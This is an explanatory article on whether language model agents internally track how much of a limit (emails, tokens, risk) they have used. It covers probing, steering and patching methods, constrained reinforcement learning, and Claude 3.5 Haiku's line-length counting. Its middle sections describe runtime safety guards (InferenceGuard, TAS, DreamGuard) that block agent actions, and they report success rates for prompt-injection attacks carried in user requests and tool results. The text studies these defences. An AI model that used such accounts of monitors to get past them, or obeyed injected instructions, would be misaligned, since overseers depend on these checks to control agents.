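# Do language model agents internally represent how much of an allowance they have used?

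## What it would mean for an agent to represent a used allowance

A language model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a search engine or a mail program. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes again. People who deploy agents usually set allowances, which are limits on how much text the agent can generate, how many tool calls it can make, how much money it can spend, or how many actions of a certain kind it can take before it has to ask. Suppose an assistant may send three emails from its user's mailbox without asking, and must ask before sending more. It has sent two when the user tells it to forward a note to a colleague, so it can forward the note without asking. If it had already sent three, it would have to ask first.

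So the right action depends on a number, 2, that is not in the request. Some safety rules need a running total for the same reason. The number could be stored in the software, in the text, or in the model's activations, the intermediate values that a network computes between its input and its next word. The activations are the hardest to test, mainly because several other quantities rise along with the used amount, and an experiment can easily measure one of those instead.

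### Where a total could sit

Models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. The harness is the software around the model that runs the tool calls and assembles the input for each step. In the email case, the input contains the rule, the user's requests and a record of the two earlier calls to the mail program. When the history is close to exceeding the window, the harness may compact it, replacing older parts with a summary or deleting them.

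Inside a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every token position has its own vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, write the update for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

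where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream on entering the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part. The MLP, a small network, works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value for each position, compares the current query with the keys at the current and all earlier positions, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted mix of the values to the current stream. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the serving software stores them in a cache. When the assistant reaches the new request, that cache is its only route back to the two emails.

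This design makes counting awkward because attention weights add up to one, so attention averages its inputs instead of adding them. The model has to get a count indirectly. For example, if an attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) gives equal weight to the opening token and to every email sent, the opening token gets a third of the weight after two emails and a quarter after three. Later layers could work out the count from that share. The number of layers also limits counting. Attention in a given layer sees earlier positions only as they were on entering that layer, so if the model added 1 to an old total at each email, every addition would take at least one more layer. A 32-layer model could count only about thirty emails this way. That is enough for three emails, but a count of two hundred tool calls would have to come from many additions in parallel, or from text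 that the model writes down and then reads back in at the bottom layer.

### Used, left over and still needed

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well agents estimate their own resource use, provides convenient notation. The agent uses an amount $c_t$ at step $t$. After $k$ steps it has used $C_k = c_1 + \dots + c_k$, and the limit is $B$. If the agent finishes at step $T$, the remaining need is $R_k = C_T - C_k$. For emails, $c_t$ is 1 when the agent sends one at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. For tokens, $c_t$ is the number the agent generates in that step. $c_t$ can also have several parts, as in a simulated warehouse in *BAGEN* where the agent uses dollars, weeks and storage space.

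| Quantity | Symbol | Emails | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | $B$ | 3 | 10,000 |
| Used amount | $C_k$ | 2 | 7,000 |
| Remaining allowance | $B - C_k$ | 1 | 3,000 |
| Remaining need | $R_k$ | 4 | 5,000 |

The agent in the last column has 3,000 tokens left and needs 5,000, so it will overrun by 2,000 unless it changes course. In the email column, the user's list has four more names on it. The used amount follows from the history alone, while the remaining allowance also depends on the limit. The remaining need is a forecast, and it would make sense even without a limit.

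The literature does not distinguish these quantities very well. Lin and colleagues ask agents to estimate their "remaining budget" but score the answers against remaining need, $R_k$, though most readers would take the phrase to mean $B - C_k$. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, also study remaining need. They look in activations for $r_t = T - t$, where $T$ is here the length of a finished answer in tokens and $t$ is the current token. A model could estimate how much of its answer is left without representing any limit or how much of one it has used.

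### Reading, recounting and keeping

An agent that stops at the right email could be doing any of three things.

An agent could read a ledger, an explicit record of the used amount. If the harness adds "2 of 3 emails used" to the input after each call, the model only has to compare two printed numbers. Harnesses do this with tokens. With a prompt from *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent sees after each step how many tokens it has left and how many the previous step used. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), one model under a tight cap of 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 construction runs. In 26 of the 48, it delivered the untouched template because it had used up its budget before writing anything. In a separate test, every tool result included the number of tokens used and remaining. The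 agent used this notice to stop in time, but the share of runs that passed did not change significantly (12 of 16 against 14 of 24).

The agent could also recount. Even without a ledger, the two calls to the mail program are still in the input. When the new request arrives, attention can pick them out and later layers can count them, so the network doesn't need to have stored the number beforehand. Sometimes the model writes the count in its reasoning, as in "I have sent two emails so far", and can then use that sentence as a ledger.

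Alternatively, the agent could keep a running total. The residual streams at positions after the second email would then hold something like "two sent", the cached keys and values would carry this total, and attention at later positions would retrieve it instead of the record of each email sent.

The agents fail in different ways. An agent that recounts needs every event within reach, and its count will be wrong if attention misses one email in a long history. An agent that keeps a running total needs only the latest total, but one bad update makes every later total wrong. Both methods fail if the harness compacts the history by deleting the two mail calls, because the model recomputes its activations from the shortened text and loses any total that is not in the summary. In a short, unaltered history, all three agents behave alike. The choice between stored and recomputed state has been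 studied more closely in simpler tasks, such as the permutation problems in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025).

### Four grades of evidence

People mean different things when they write that a network "represents" something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, sorts the meanings into three levels. At the first, an internal state carries information about a thing. At the second, the information is relevant to the system's goals, or is in a format that the rest of the system could use. At the third, the system actually uses it. The review does not rank the levels, since each suits different research. For a rule about emails, though, the relevant level is actual use, and the evidence for it comes in four grades.

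In the weakest sense, an agent represents a used allowance if its behaviour varies with the amount used. For example, an assistant might send another email without asking when it has sent two, but ask first when it has sent three. This may be all that matters to someone deploying the assistant. But the behaviour is equally consistent with the assistant reading a stated total, recounting its emails each time or keeping a running count. It could also have a cruder explanation, such as a general tendency to ask more often in long conversations.

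At the next grade up, a probe can decode the used amount. Researchers run the model on many histories, record the residual stream $h$ at some layer and position, and fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ comes as close as possible to the used amount. They then test the fit on new histories. Success shows only that the information is present in an accessible form. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes on Qwen3 14B often recovered which broader category a concept belonged to, but the directions they found only weakly affected the words the model predicted. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed probe shows only that the quantity is not linearly decodable where the researchers looked.

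Being able to state an amount also doesn't guarantee being able to act on it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, a method for training models to keep to a requested length, trained four models only to count the words in a text. The models' scores for obeying a length limit barely changed, with one Qwen model going from 46.0 to 46.8 and one Llama model from 40.9 to 40.7. When reinforcement learning on length followed the counting practice, scores were on average 3.9 points higher than with the same reinforcement learning alone.

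At the third grade, editing the decoded direction changes behaviour. In steering, researchers add a multiple of $w$ to the residual stream while the model generates. Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along their direction for remaining length as it answered school mathematics problems. The average answer ranged from 155 to 283 tokens depending on the size and sign of the multiple, compared with 227 without steering. Steering the mail assistant towards "more sent" should likewise make it ask when it has sent only two emails. Activation patching replaces activations instead of adding to them. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes a form in which researchers save the residual stream from one run, put it into another run one layer at a time, and see which layers restore the first run's behaviour. For the mail assistant, they would take the residual stream from a history with three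 sent emails and put it into a history with two.

An edit can work by a route that the model does not normally take. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their steering shows the direction can control length, not that the unedited model uses it, and they ran no comparison with random directions. Patching has a different weakness, because the swapped vector also carries everything else that differed between the two histories. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats the standard advice to treat a successful patch as evidence of a causal contribution under one set-up, not as an account of the whole algorithm.

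The top grade is that the unedited model relies on the quantity. One way to test this is to delete the quantity and see whether the decision breaks, but *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found that the common deletion method leaves the quantity in place. The paper's models were mostly small, with a few pretrained ones of up to 410 million parameters, and had to track a running state. One task was bracket depth, the number of brackets opened minus the number closed so far, which is similar to a used amount. After Jiang removed the single direction that a probe had found, a fresh probe on the edited activations was as accurate as the old one. A two-number example explains why. If the state holds a value $y$ twice, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy, deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second. Whether the model breaks depends on which copy it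 used, so the test cannot show whether the model needed $y$.

Jiang addressed this by deleting directions until newly trained probes scored near chance, or until a cap on deletions was reached, and comparing the damage with that from deleting equally many random directions. On parity and permutations, the small models had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance when one direction was deleted. When the whole set was deleted, they lost between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, compared with no more than 4% for random sets. On bracket depth, the transformer lost 83% when 32 directions were deleted, compared with 4% for random ones. In one training run on parity, however, the model solved the task as well as before even though newly trained probes fell to chance. A quantity may also survive linear erasure in some nonlinear form.

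Showing that a model relies on an internal total does not establish where the total came from, because a model that copies "2" from a printed ledger into its residual stream can rely on that copy too.

### What can pass for a total

Token position is the most troublesome confound, because it rises with the number of tokens used. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) shows that absolute position affects attention even in models that encode position only as the distance between two tokens, as many do. One source is that each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the sum that normalises its attention weights has one more term at every position. Another is the residual stream. The effect of both on attention was largest over the first two dozen tokens. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings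 Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that a probe can read absolute position from the hidden layers of models with no position encoding, and that the information builds up within the first few layers. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) splits each hidden state into a positional vector and a semantic one.

A probe for tokens used can therefore succeed even if the model doesn't represent an allowance. Zhang and colleagues predicted the length of a finished answer from the hidden state at its last token, and in Qwen2.5-7B the correlation was high from layer 2 onwards. They interpret this as a basic ability to count the length of the current context. But the last token's position is the prompt length plus the answer length, and position is available in the early layers, so it alone could produce most of this result. (Their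 other probe, at the first token of the answer, concerns remaining need and starts to work around layer 10.) In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) predicted how many tokens of a summary a model had generated so far, and explained up to 99% of the variance from the attention output of the second layer. Position could account for much of this result too.

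Moon and colleagues also used a two-layer neural network as their probe, which raises a different worry that a strong enough probe may compute the answer itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, train the same kind of probe on labels that only the probe itself could learn. They call a probe selective if it does well on the real task and badly on this control. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy.

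Even a linear probe can output a total that the model never computed, because a linear probe computes a weighted sum. If the residual stream holds one mark for "first email sent" and another for "second email sent", a probe that gives each mark a weight of 1 will output 2, even if the model never added them. Jiang makes a related point about bracket depth, which is easy to read from any state that holds counts of opening and closing brackets.

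If the prompt states the amount used, a probe may detect only a trace of those digits, and the agent may answer correctly just by reading them. Lin and colleagues include a summary of usage so far each time they question an agent. This is reasonable because they want forecasts, but their results cannot show whether the agent had its own total.

### The matched test

This suggests an experiment that compares two histories with the same number of tokens but different used amounts, and no printed counter. For the mail assistant, each history could contain four tool calls, with two emails sent and two drafts saved in one history, and three emails sent and one draft saved in the other. The recipients and messages are the same, and neutral filler makes the token counts equal. Both histories end with a saved draft, so the latest call doesn't distinguish them, and the order of the earlier calls varies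 across many such pairs. The same request then appears at the same position in both histories, but the assistant may send the email only in the history with two sends and has to ask in the one with three.

With a token allowance, two histories can be equally long but differ in the amount used if only some tokens count against the allowance. In the prompt from *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents*, the agent's own output counts, but replies from the environment don't. A history with 7,000 tokens of output and 3,000 of replies is then as long as one with 3,000 of output and 7,000 of replies, but it has used 4,000 more tokens of the allowance. If the allowance is the context window, no such pair exists before the first compaction. Every token counts against the window, so the amount used equals the position, and a model that represents one also represents the other.

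Other work has tested parts of the design. *RoutePrism* (2026), a study of agents' memories, padded one field of paired prompts with neutral text until the token counts matched exactly, and in a further control also aligned the point where the question begins. The differences in the agents' answers persisted. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) shows how strongly length can confound probe results. Its probes used sentence embeddings to estimate how many propositions a text contains. Token count alone correlated with the true number at 0.81, better than two of the three probes. Once the analysis held length constant, token count no longer predicted that number, but the probes kept correlations of 0.40 to 0.49. For cases where lengths have to vary, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a fallback. It trains a second probe on labels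 shuffled among states at the same position. That probe can learn only the average for each position, so any improvement the real probe shows over it does not come from position.

If a probe can tell the matched histories apart, position and printed digits can't explain the difference, but the assistant could still be either recounting its calls or keeping a total. Distinguishing these requires patching the cache. The patch leaves the entries for the four tool calls as they were in the two-email history and replaces the entries between the last call and the request with those from the three-email history. The assistant should then ask if it fetches a kept total, and send if it goes back to the calls. The equal lengths help here too, because every entry in one cache has a counterpart at the same position in the other.

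## Risk budgets: why a rule about history needs a running total

Suppose an agent may take risks that add up to no more than 1.0 over a whole job, and running an unfamiliar script adds 0.4. Two agents have reached the same screen, which offers to run the script. One has used 0.3 so far and the other 0.8. The first may run the script, because its total would be 0.7, but the second may not, because its total would be 1.2. If both agents follow a policy that takes only the screen as input, they will be equally likely to run the script. If the policy never runs it, the first agent gives up something it was allowed to do. If the policy runs it even occasionally, the second agent will sometimes exceed its limit.

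So to follow this rule, a policy needs the running total, or at least the history to calculate it from. The theory comes from reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, and most of it concerns robots and simulated pendulums.

### Limits on the average and limits on every run

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward and a cost for every step, and a budget $B$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A Markovian policy chooses its action based only on the current state and the step number.

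With $C_k$ as the used amount after $k$ steps, as before, and $H$ as the last step of the run, a limit can take either of two forms:

$$\mathbb{E}[C_H] \le B \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Pr[\,C_k \le B \text{ for every } k \le H\,] = 1$$

The condition on the left limits the average over many runs, so a run that uses little of the budget can make up for one that uses a lot. The condition on the right applies to every run at every moment. McMahan and Zhu call this an anytime constraint in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and point out that a car can't drive on the fuel it is expected to have.

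Whether an agent needs to know its total depends on which of these limits applies. With a limit on the average, there is always an optimal Markovian policy if random choices are allowed. With an anytime constraint, McMahan and Zhu prove that ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily bad. A two-step example shows why. In the first step, the agent incurs a cost of either $B$ or 0, with equal probability, whatever it does. In the second, it can take an action that earns $x$ and costs $B$, or do nothing at no cost. An agent that knows the first cost takes the action only if that cost was 0. It earns $x/2$ on average and never exceeds the budget. An agent that doesn't know the first cost takes the action with some fixed probability $p$, and exceeds the budget with probability $p/2$. To obey the limit, it must set $p = 0$, so it earns nothing.

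Under the average limit, the same agent could set $p = 1/2$, since its expected cost would be $B/2 + B/2 = B$. But it would spend $2B$ in a quarter of runs. Lowering the average limit stops these overruns only when the limit reaches $B/2$, and at that limit the agent never takes the paid action.

### Putting the total into the state

McMahan and Zhu fix this by adding the amount used so far to the state, so $s$ becomes the pair $(s, C)$. An action is available only if $C + c \le B$ for every possible cost $c$ of that action, and after each step the actual cost is added to $C$. In this enlarged process a Markovian policy is enough again, and ordinary reinforcement learning methods can find it. The agent doesn't have to remember each cost, because only the sum affects which actions are still available. For example, if each of 20 steps costs either 0 or 0.1, there are over a million possible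 cost histories but only 21 possible totals.

An agent that knows the total still has to work out how to use the rest of its budget well. McMahan and Zhu show that finding the best plan is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because it includes the problem of packing the most valuable items into a knapsack of limited capacity. An agent can also obey the limit at one step and find that every action at the next step would exceed it. This can't happen if an action that uses none of the budget, such as stopping to ask, is always available.

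*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) had already added a similar quantity to the state, the remaining allowance $z$, which starts at the limit and falls with every cost. While $z$ is at least zero, the agent incurs the ordinary cost of its task. When $z$ is negative, it incurs a penalty instead, which is infinite in the theory and a large constant in practice. Costs are never negative, so $z$ can't recover once it falls below zero. The penalty turns an objective about averages into a guarantee about individual runs, because if it is infinite, any policy with a finite average cost must stay within the limit "almost surely", meaning with probability one.

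In experiments on a simulated double pendulum, two methods that limit average use met their limit by using little of the allowance from some starting positions and too much from others. When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but hid the added number, $z$, from the policy, the policy used much less than its budget and did its task worse, like an agent that has to assume the worst about its past. On a single pendulum, hiding $z$ did little harm, because all the runs started near the same position and the time alone roughly indicated how much allowance remained. Token position poses the same problem in language models.

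In a more complicated navigation task, a few runs still exceeded the limit despite the guarantee. But because the limit enters only as the starting value of $z$, a policy trained on random limits between 5 and 100 could stay within limits of 40 and 80 without retraining.

A running total can help even when the limit is on the average. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) study never-ending tasks with a limit on long-run average cost. They assume that an optimal policy without memory exists, but their algorithm still adds the cumulative violation to the state while it learns. As this total grows, the algorithm penalises further violations more heavily, up to a ceiling. With high probability, the total violation after $T$ steps grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. The analysis relies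 on the penalty being bounded, but a bounded penalty doesn't keep every run within a limit, as an infinite penalty would.

### A safety budget for generated text

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, carried the method over to language models. Their system, InferenceGuard, steers a model's answers during generation and leaves its weights unchanged. The budget covers the harmfulness of the text in one answer, so there are no tool calls or permissions. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and an action is the next token. A separate cost model gives each partial answer a safety cost, $\ell_t$. With a budget of $d$, the remaining allowance after token $t$ is

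$$\omega_t = d - \sum_{k=0}^{t} \gamma^k \ell_k$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later costs count for less. Updating $\omega$ directly would mean multiplying each new cost by $\gamma^t$, which depends on the step number. Ji and colleagues therefore track a scaled version, $z_t = \omega_{t-1}/\gamma^t$, which has a simpler update:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - \ell_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

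For example, with $d = 10$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and costs of 4 and then 3, $z$ goes from 10 to 6.67 and then to 4.07. If $\gamma = 1$, $z$ is the remaining budget.

Ji and colleagues then modify the task cost, which is low for helpful answers. It stays the same while $z_t$ is positive and becomes a large constant once $z_t$ reaches zero. A small network, the critic, estimates how a partial answer will turn out. Its inputs are the keys and values that the model has cached for all earlier tokens, an output of the model's last layer, and $z_t$ as a plain number. One part of the critic predicts whether any budget will be left at the end of the answer, and the other predicts the final task cost. To train the critic, they sampled five answers to each training prompt.

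During generation, InferenceGuard samples several continuations, each a block of tokens. A continuation gets the large penalty if the critic estimates its chance of staying within budget at half or less. The system keeps the continuations with the lowest scores and extends them. For finished answers, it uses the actual value of $z$ instead of the critic's prediction. Another version works without a critic when the system can query safety costs midway through an answer.

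Supplying $z_t$ to the critic is sensible engineering, but the results therefore don't show whether the model's own activations contain the total. Training a critic without $z_t$ would be a natural first test, though the critic, like any strong probe, might compute the total itself rather than read it from the activations.

In theory, the optimal policy stays within budget with probability one if three conditions hold. The model's internal state must determine the costs and the next state just as the full text does. The reshaped cost, with a finite penalty, must be bounded and non-negative and satisfy some continuity conditions. Some policy must also have finite cost under the infinite penalty, which requires that the model can produce a safe answer at all. InferenceGuard only approximates the optimal policy, because it uses a learned critic, a finite penalty and a limited number of samples.

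In the experiments, an answer counted as safe if its total cost was at most 10. InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within this budget with Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which does. With Alpaca-7B, it therefore fell short of the optimal policy, which would never exceed the budget. The costs came from a cost model, not from people's judgments of harm. The rival methods, which added a fixed multiple of the safety cost to the task cost, sometimes had a reasonable average cost but didn't keep individual answers within the budget.

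Ji and colleagues also added $z$ to two methods that choose one token at a time, but it didn't help. It had no influence on these methods until the budget ran out, and afterwards they couldn't recover. A running total was useful only with some way of looking ahead.

### An outside ledger and a guard with memory

Two systems from 2026 apply related ideas to agents that use tools. One keeps an explicit total in software, and the other trains a separate network to track how risk develops.

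*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, TAS, that keeps a running total of the safety cost, $C_t$, outside the model. When the agent proposes an action, TAS samples 200 possible outputs of that step and assigns each a cost. It takes a weighted average of roughly the highest 5% of these costs and compares it with the remaining allowance, $B - C_t$, where $B$ is 20. If the average is lower, TAS allows the action. If the two are equal, it allows the action and then ends the job. If the average is higher, it rejects the action, returns to the previous state and asks the agent for another. After several failed attempts, such as three, it gives a fixed safe reply and stops. TAS uses the worst outcomes because most steps are harmless, so an average over all outcomes could hide a small chance of serious harm.

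To calculate how much risk each request adds to the running total, TAS combines a formula that uses hand-set numbers with a score from a second language model. By the formula alone, a low-risk tool that only reads adds $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. A high-risk tool that sends something over the network adds $6 \times 1.8 = 10.8$, if no personal data or outside recipient is involved. On these numbers, the agent could send once, but a second request would bring the total to 21.6, so TAS would reject it even if it were identical to the first.

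Pan and colleagues tested TAS on four large models. Attackers who put instructions in the user's request succeeded in 45% of cases on average, compared with 77% without a defence. Those who put instructions in tool results succeeded in 30% of cases, compared with 49%. Without attacks, the agents did about as well with TAS (64% of tasks) as without it (62%). On AgentDojo, another benchmark for tool-using agents, TAS reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9%. TAS required 2.34 times as much computation, mostly for sampling.

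It is less clear how much of this is due to the running total. Removing the shared budget raised the success rate of direct attacks to 86%, but presumably also removed the check that rejects actions. A version without the sequential model of risk let 57% succeed. Isolating the effect of the running total would require a comparison with a fixed threshold at every step, using the same costs but ignoring what the agent has already spent, and this comparison is missing. Pan and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 36.68% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but this is exactly the share of tasks it failed to complete. By the same measure, the undefended agent has a rate of 43.26%, even though it has no defence to raise a false alarm.

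*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses no ledger; its guard is a separate recurrent network that carries a fixed-size state from one step to the next. A frozen 4-billion-parameter language model turns the text into vectors for this network. Before each action, the guard predicts the state that would follow and computes two scores, one for immediate hazard and one for risk that has built up over the run. The paper gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each step could be routine, but together they expose confidential data.

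Unlike a transformer, a recurrent network can't go back and recount, so anything it uses from earlier steps must be in its state. But the state doesn't have to contain a used amount. In training, the target for built-up risk is 1 at a hazardous step, and for a fixed number of steps before it the target is

$$y_t = e^{-(t^* - t - 1)/\rho}$$

where $t^*$ is the step of the first hazard and $\rho$ sets how fast the target fades. With $\rho = 2$, the targets for the three steps before the hazard would be 0.37, 0.61 and 1. Runs without a hazard have a target of 0 throughout. So the guard learns how close a hazard is, which is a forecast. Two agents could have taken the same risks so far and still have different targets, because only one of them went on to cause harm.

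DreamGuard then smooths this score with a moving average, combines it with the immediate score, and lets the action pass, holds it or blocks it. The smoothed score can fall again after some harmless steps, whereas the amount an agent has used of a risk budget never goes down.

On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over many steps, DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. The best rival flagged as many unsafe runs but also a third of the safe ones. DreamGuard stepped in before the first hazard in 96.3% of unsafe runs, an average of 3.6 steps early. All the detection rates for this benchmark are multiples of 1/27, which suggests a test set of only about 27 safe and 27 unsafe runs. The guard's training data also came from the same benchmark. On AgentDojo, it flagged 76.9% of unsafe runs and 29.4% of safe ones. With GPT-5.1 as a live agent, it reached a safety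 rate of 72.9% and kept 90.4% of task utility. A call took about 25 milliseconds.

Removing DreamGuard's recurrent model raised its false alarm rate from 9.8% to 73.7% on ASSE-Security, a benchmark of security failures such as data leaks. This suggests that memory helps the guard, but ASSE-Security contains mainly immediate hazards, so it isn't the best test of memory for accumulated risk. The result also concerns the guard's state, not the agent's. DreamGuard would work just as well if the agent had no representation of risk.

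### When the transcript is enough

A transformer already receives its whole history as input, so in InferenceGuard's setting, adding $z_t$ to the state provides no new information. The state contains every token, and the cost model computes its costs from those tokens, so the text determines $z_t$. Adding it does save the critic a difficult calculation. McMahan and Zhu's proof doesn't contradict this, because it concerns policies that lack part of the cost history, whereas an agent with a complete record could add up its costs again.

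So the argument for state shows only that an agent must have the total, or something it can derive the total from, available when it decides. It doesn't show that a model must store the total in its activations, let alone that any model does.

The objection holds only if the record is complete and shows how much of the budget each action used, which is often not the case in practice. Compaction may have removed part of the record. If that part includes an action that used 0.5, an agent that has used 0.8 will appear to have used only 0.3, and it will run the script it should have refused.

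The agent may also never learn the costs. TAS computes them with its own rules and a second language model, so unless the harness prints them, the agent can only guess how much of its budget it has used. In McMahan and Zhu's two-step example, the agent has no basis for a guess, because the first cost is random and doesn't depend on the action. Software outside the model then has to keep the total, or at least report each cost as it arises.

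The work may also be split across sessions or agents. If an allowance covers a week, an agent that starts a new session on Tuesday has no record of Monday's actions unless someone supplies one. The same is true when several agents share one allowance, since each has only its own transcript. In either case, an agent could correctly add up everything in its context and still exceed the limit.

A model with a complete record of its actions can still get the total risk wrong. To count emails, it only has to pick out events of one kind, but to add up risk, it also has to determine each action's risk and weight the action by it. Whether a given model can do this over a long history has to be tested.

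### What one unit of risk means

Risk has no agreed unit, unlike tokens, which anyone using the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) will count the same way. Ji and colleagues' budget of 10 is in the units of a learned cost model, while the budget of 20 in TAS depends on hand-set numbers and a language model's judgement. DreamGuard's scores lie between 0 and 1, and Lin, Yu and colleagues set its thresholds by how often it may raise false alarms on safe runs. These scales can't be converted into one another, so it makes no sense to ask which system allows more risk.

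It isn't obvious that risks should be added. If a score of 0.4 means a 40% chance of causing harm, two independent actions with that score have a $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ chance of causing harm at least once, not 80%. The sum is still a useful upper bound and can be a reasonable choice for a cautious limit. But it can also be too low if each action is scored without considering the others. In the public link case, scoring the three routine steps separately would give three small scores and miss the harm, which comes from their combination. TAS tries to avoid this by giving its scorer the context of the job. An action's score then depends on the history too, so the agent would need more than a total to predict it.

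Someone also has to choose the limit. Pan and colleagues tried budgets from 5 to 10,000 and found that larger ones let the agents complete more tasks but made them less safe. They chose 20 as a good compromise on their benchmarks. Tuning a defence this way is sensible, but it doesn't show how much harm a budget of 20 permits.

### Probes of risk in an agent's own activations

No published experiment appears to have decoded an accumulated total of risk from an agent's own activations. Several probes for danger exist, but they predict other quantities. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) fits a linear probe that gives the probability that an agent's trajectory is unsafe. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) comes closer because it probes command-line agents before each action, when their input contains the accumulated history, but its labels mark either the current step or a later one as harmful or benign.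 The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that reads the hidden states of Ling-3.0-flash as the model generates text. When the text so far was safe, higher scores went with a greater risk of unsafe text later, so this probe forecasts risk the model has not yet incurred.

None of these targets would reliably separate the two agents described at the start of this section. Neither agent has exceeded its limit or done anything forbidden, so a label for harm so far would be "safe" for both, even though one has 0.7 of its allowance left and the other has 0.2.

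A probe trained on the spent total itself might detect how dangerous a history looks instead of the total. One way around this is to state in the prompt how much each action adds to the total, then swap the amounts. Suppose an agent has deleted one file and sent two messages. If deleting a file adds 0.4 and sending a message adds 0.1, the total is 0.6. If the prompt reverses the two amounts, the same actions come to 0.9. The history looks equally dangerous in both versions, so a probe that recovers the right total in each must be using the amounts as well as the actions.

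## Counting characters against a line limit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers have traced a mechanism inside a language model that represents a used amount, a limit and the difference between them for a simpler quantity than risk, the length of a line of text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, predicts where lines end in documents with a fixed line width. Models see many such documents in training, including emails, source code files and court rulings.

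The model receives text only as a sequence of token numbers, which don't include each token's character count or the position of the right-hand margin. To predict a line break, it has to work out how long the current line is, how long lines in the document can be, and whether the next word will fit.

In the paper's main example, the limit is 50 characters. After two full lines, the third reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word is "aluminum", which with its space would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46. In the earlier notation, $B = 50$, $C = 42$ and the remaining allowance is 8. The model may write a word that takes $c$ characters, including its space, if $C + c \le B$, which is the same test that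 McMahan and Zhu apply to an agent's actions.

The prompt never states the 50-character limit. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word would have brought it to 53, so the limit could be anywhere from 49 to 52. The second line doesn't narrow this range. The earlier lines therefore don't rule out "aluminum" fitting, but adding it would make the current line longer than either of them. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines into one limit.

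The wider tests used a collection of prose with its line breaks removed and the text wrapped again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line. The variety of widths matters for interpreting the results because, if every line had the same limit, the number of characters used would determine the number remaining, and a probe for one would read the other equally well.

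### Adding up the characters

Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching, with little success. They later concluded they had been looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They made progress with sparse features, which are directions in activation space that a separately trained network identifies because each is active on only a small share of inputs. On the "aluminum" prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened which others, then studied the attention heads involved.

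The model starts its count from the token embeddings, which already contain information about each token's length. Several heads in the first layer combine these lengths. For the first few tokens of a line, each of these heads attends only to the preceding newline. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, so the newline gets less. The share of attention on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line has so far, much as the share on the opening token could indicate the number of emails sent.

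Each head converts this into characters at about four per token. Suppose a head attends only to the newline for $s$ tokens, and can then spread its attention over at most $r$ tokens. While it attends to the newline, it pushes the estimate towards $4s$ characters. Once the newline gets no attention, the line must have at least $s + r$ tokens, so the head pushes the estimate towards $4(s + r)$. With $s = 4$ and $r = 8$, these values are 16 and 48. The head then adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Other heads switch at different points, and the sum of the heads' outputs gives a finer estimate than any single head.

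If the words, the number and the comma are one token each, the example line has eight tokens so far. At four characters per token, that gives only 32 characters, which is ten too few, so the adjustment for long words such as "element" has to make up most of the difference.

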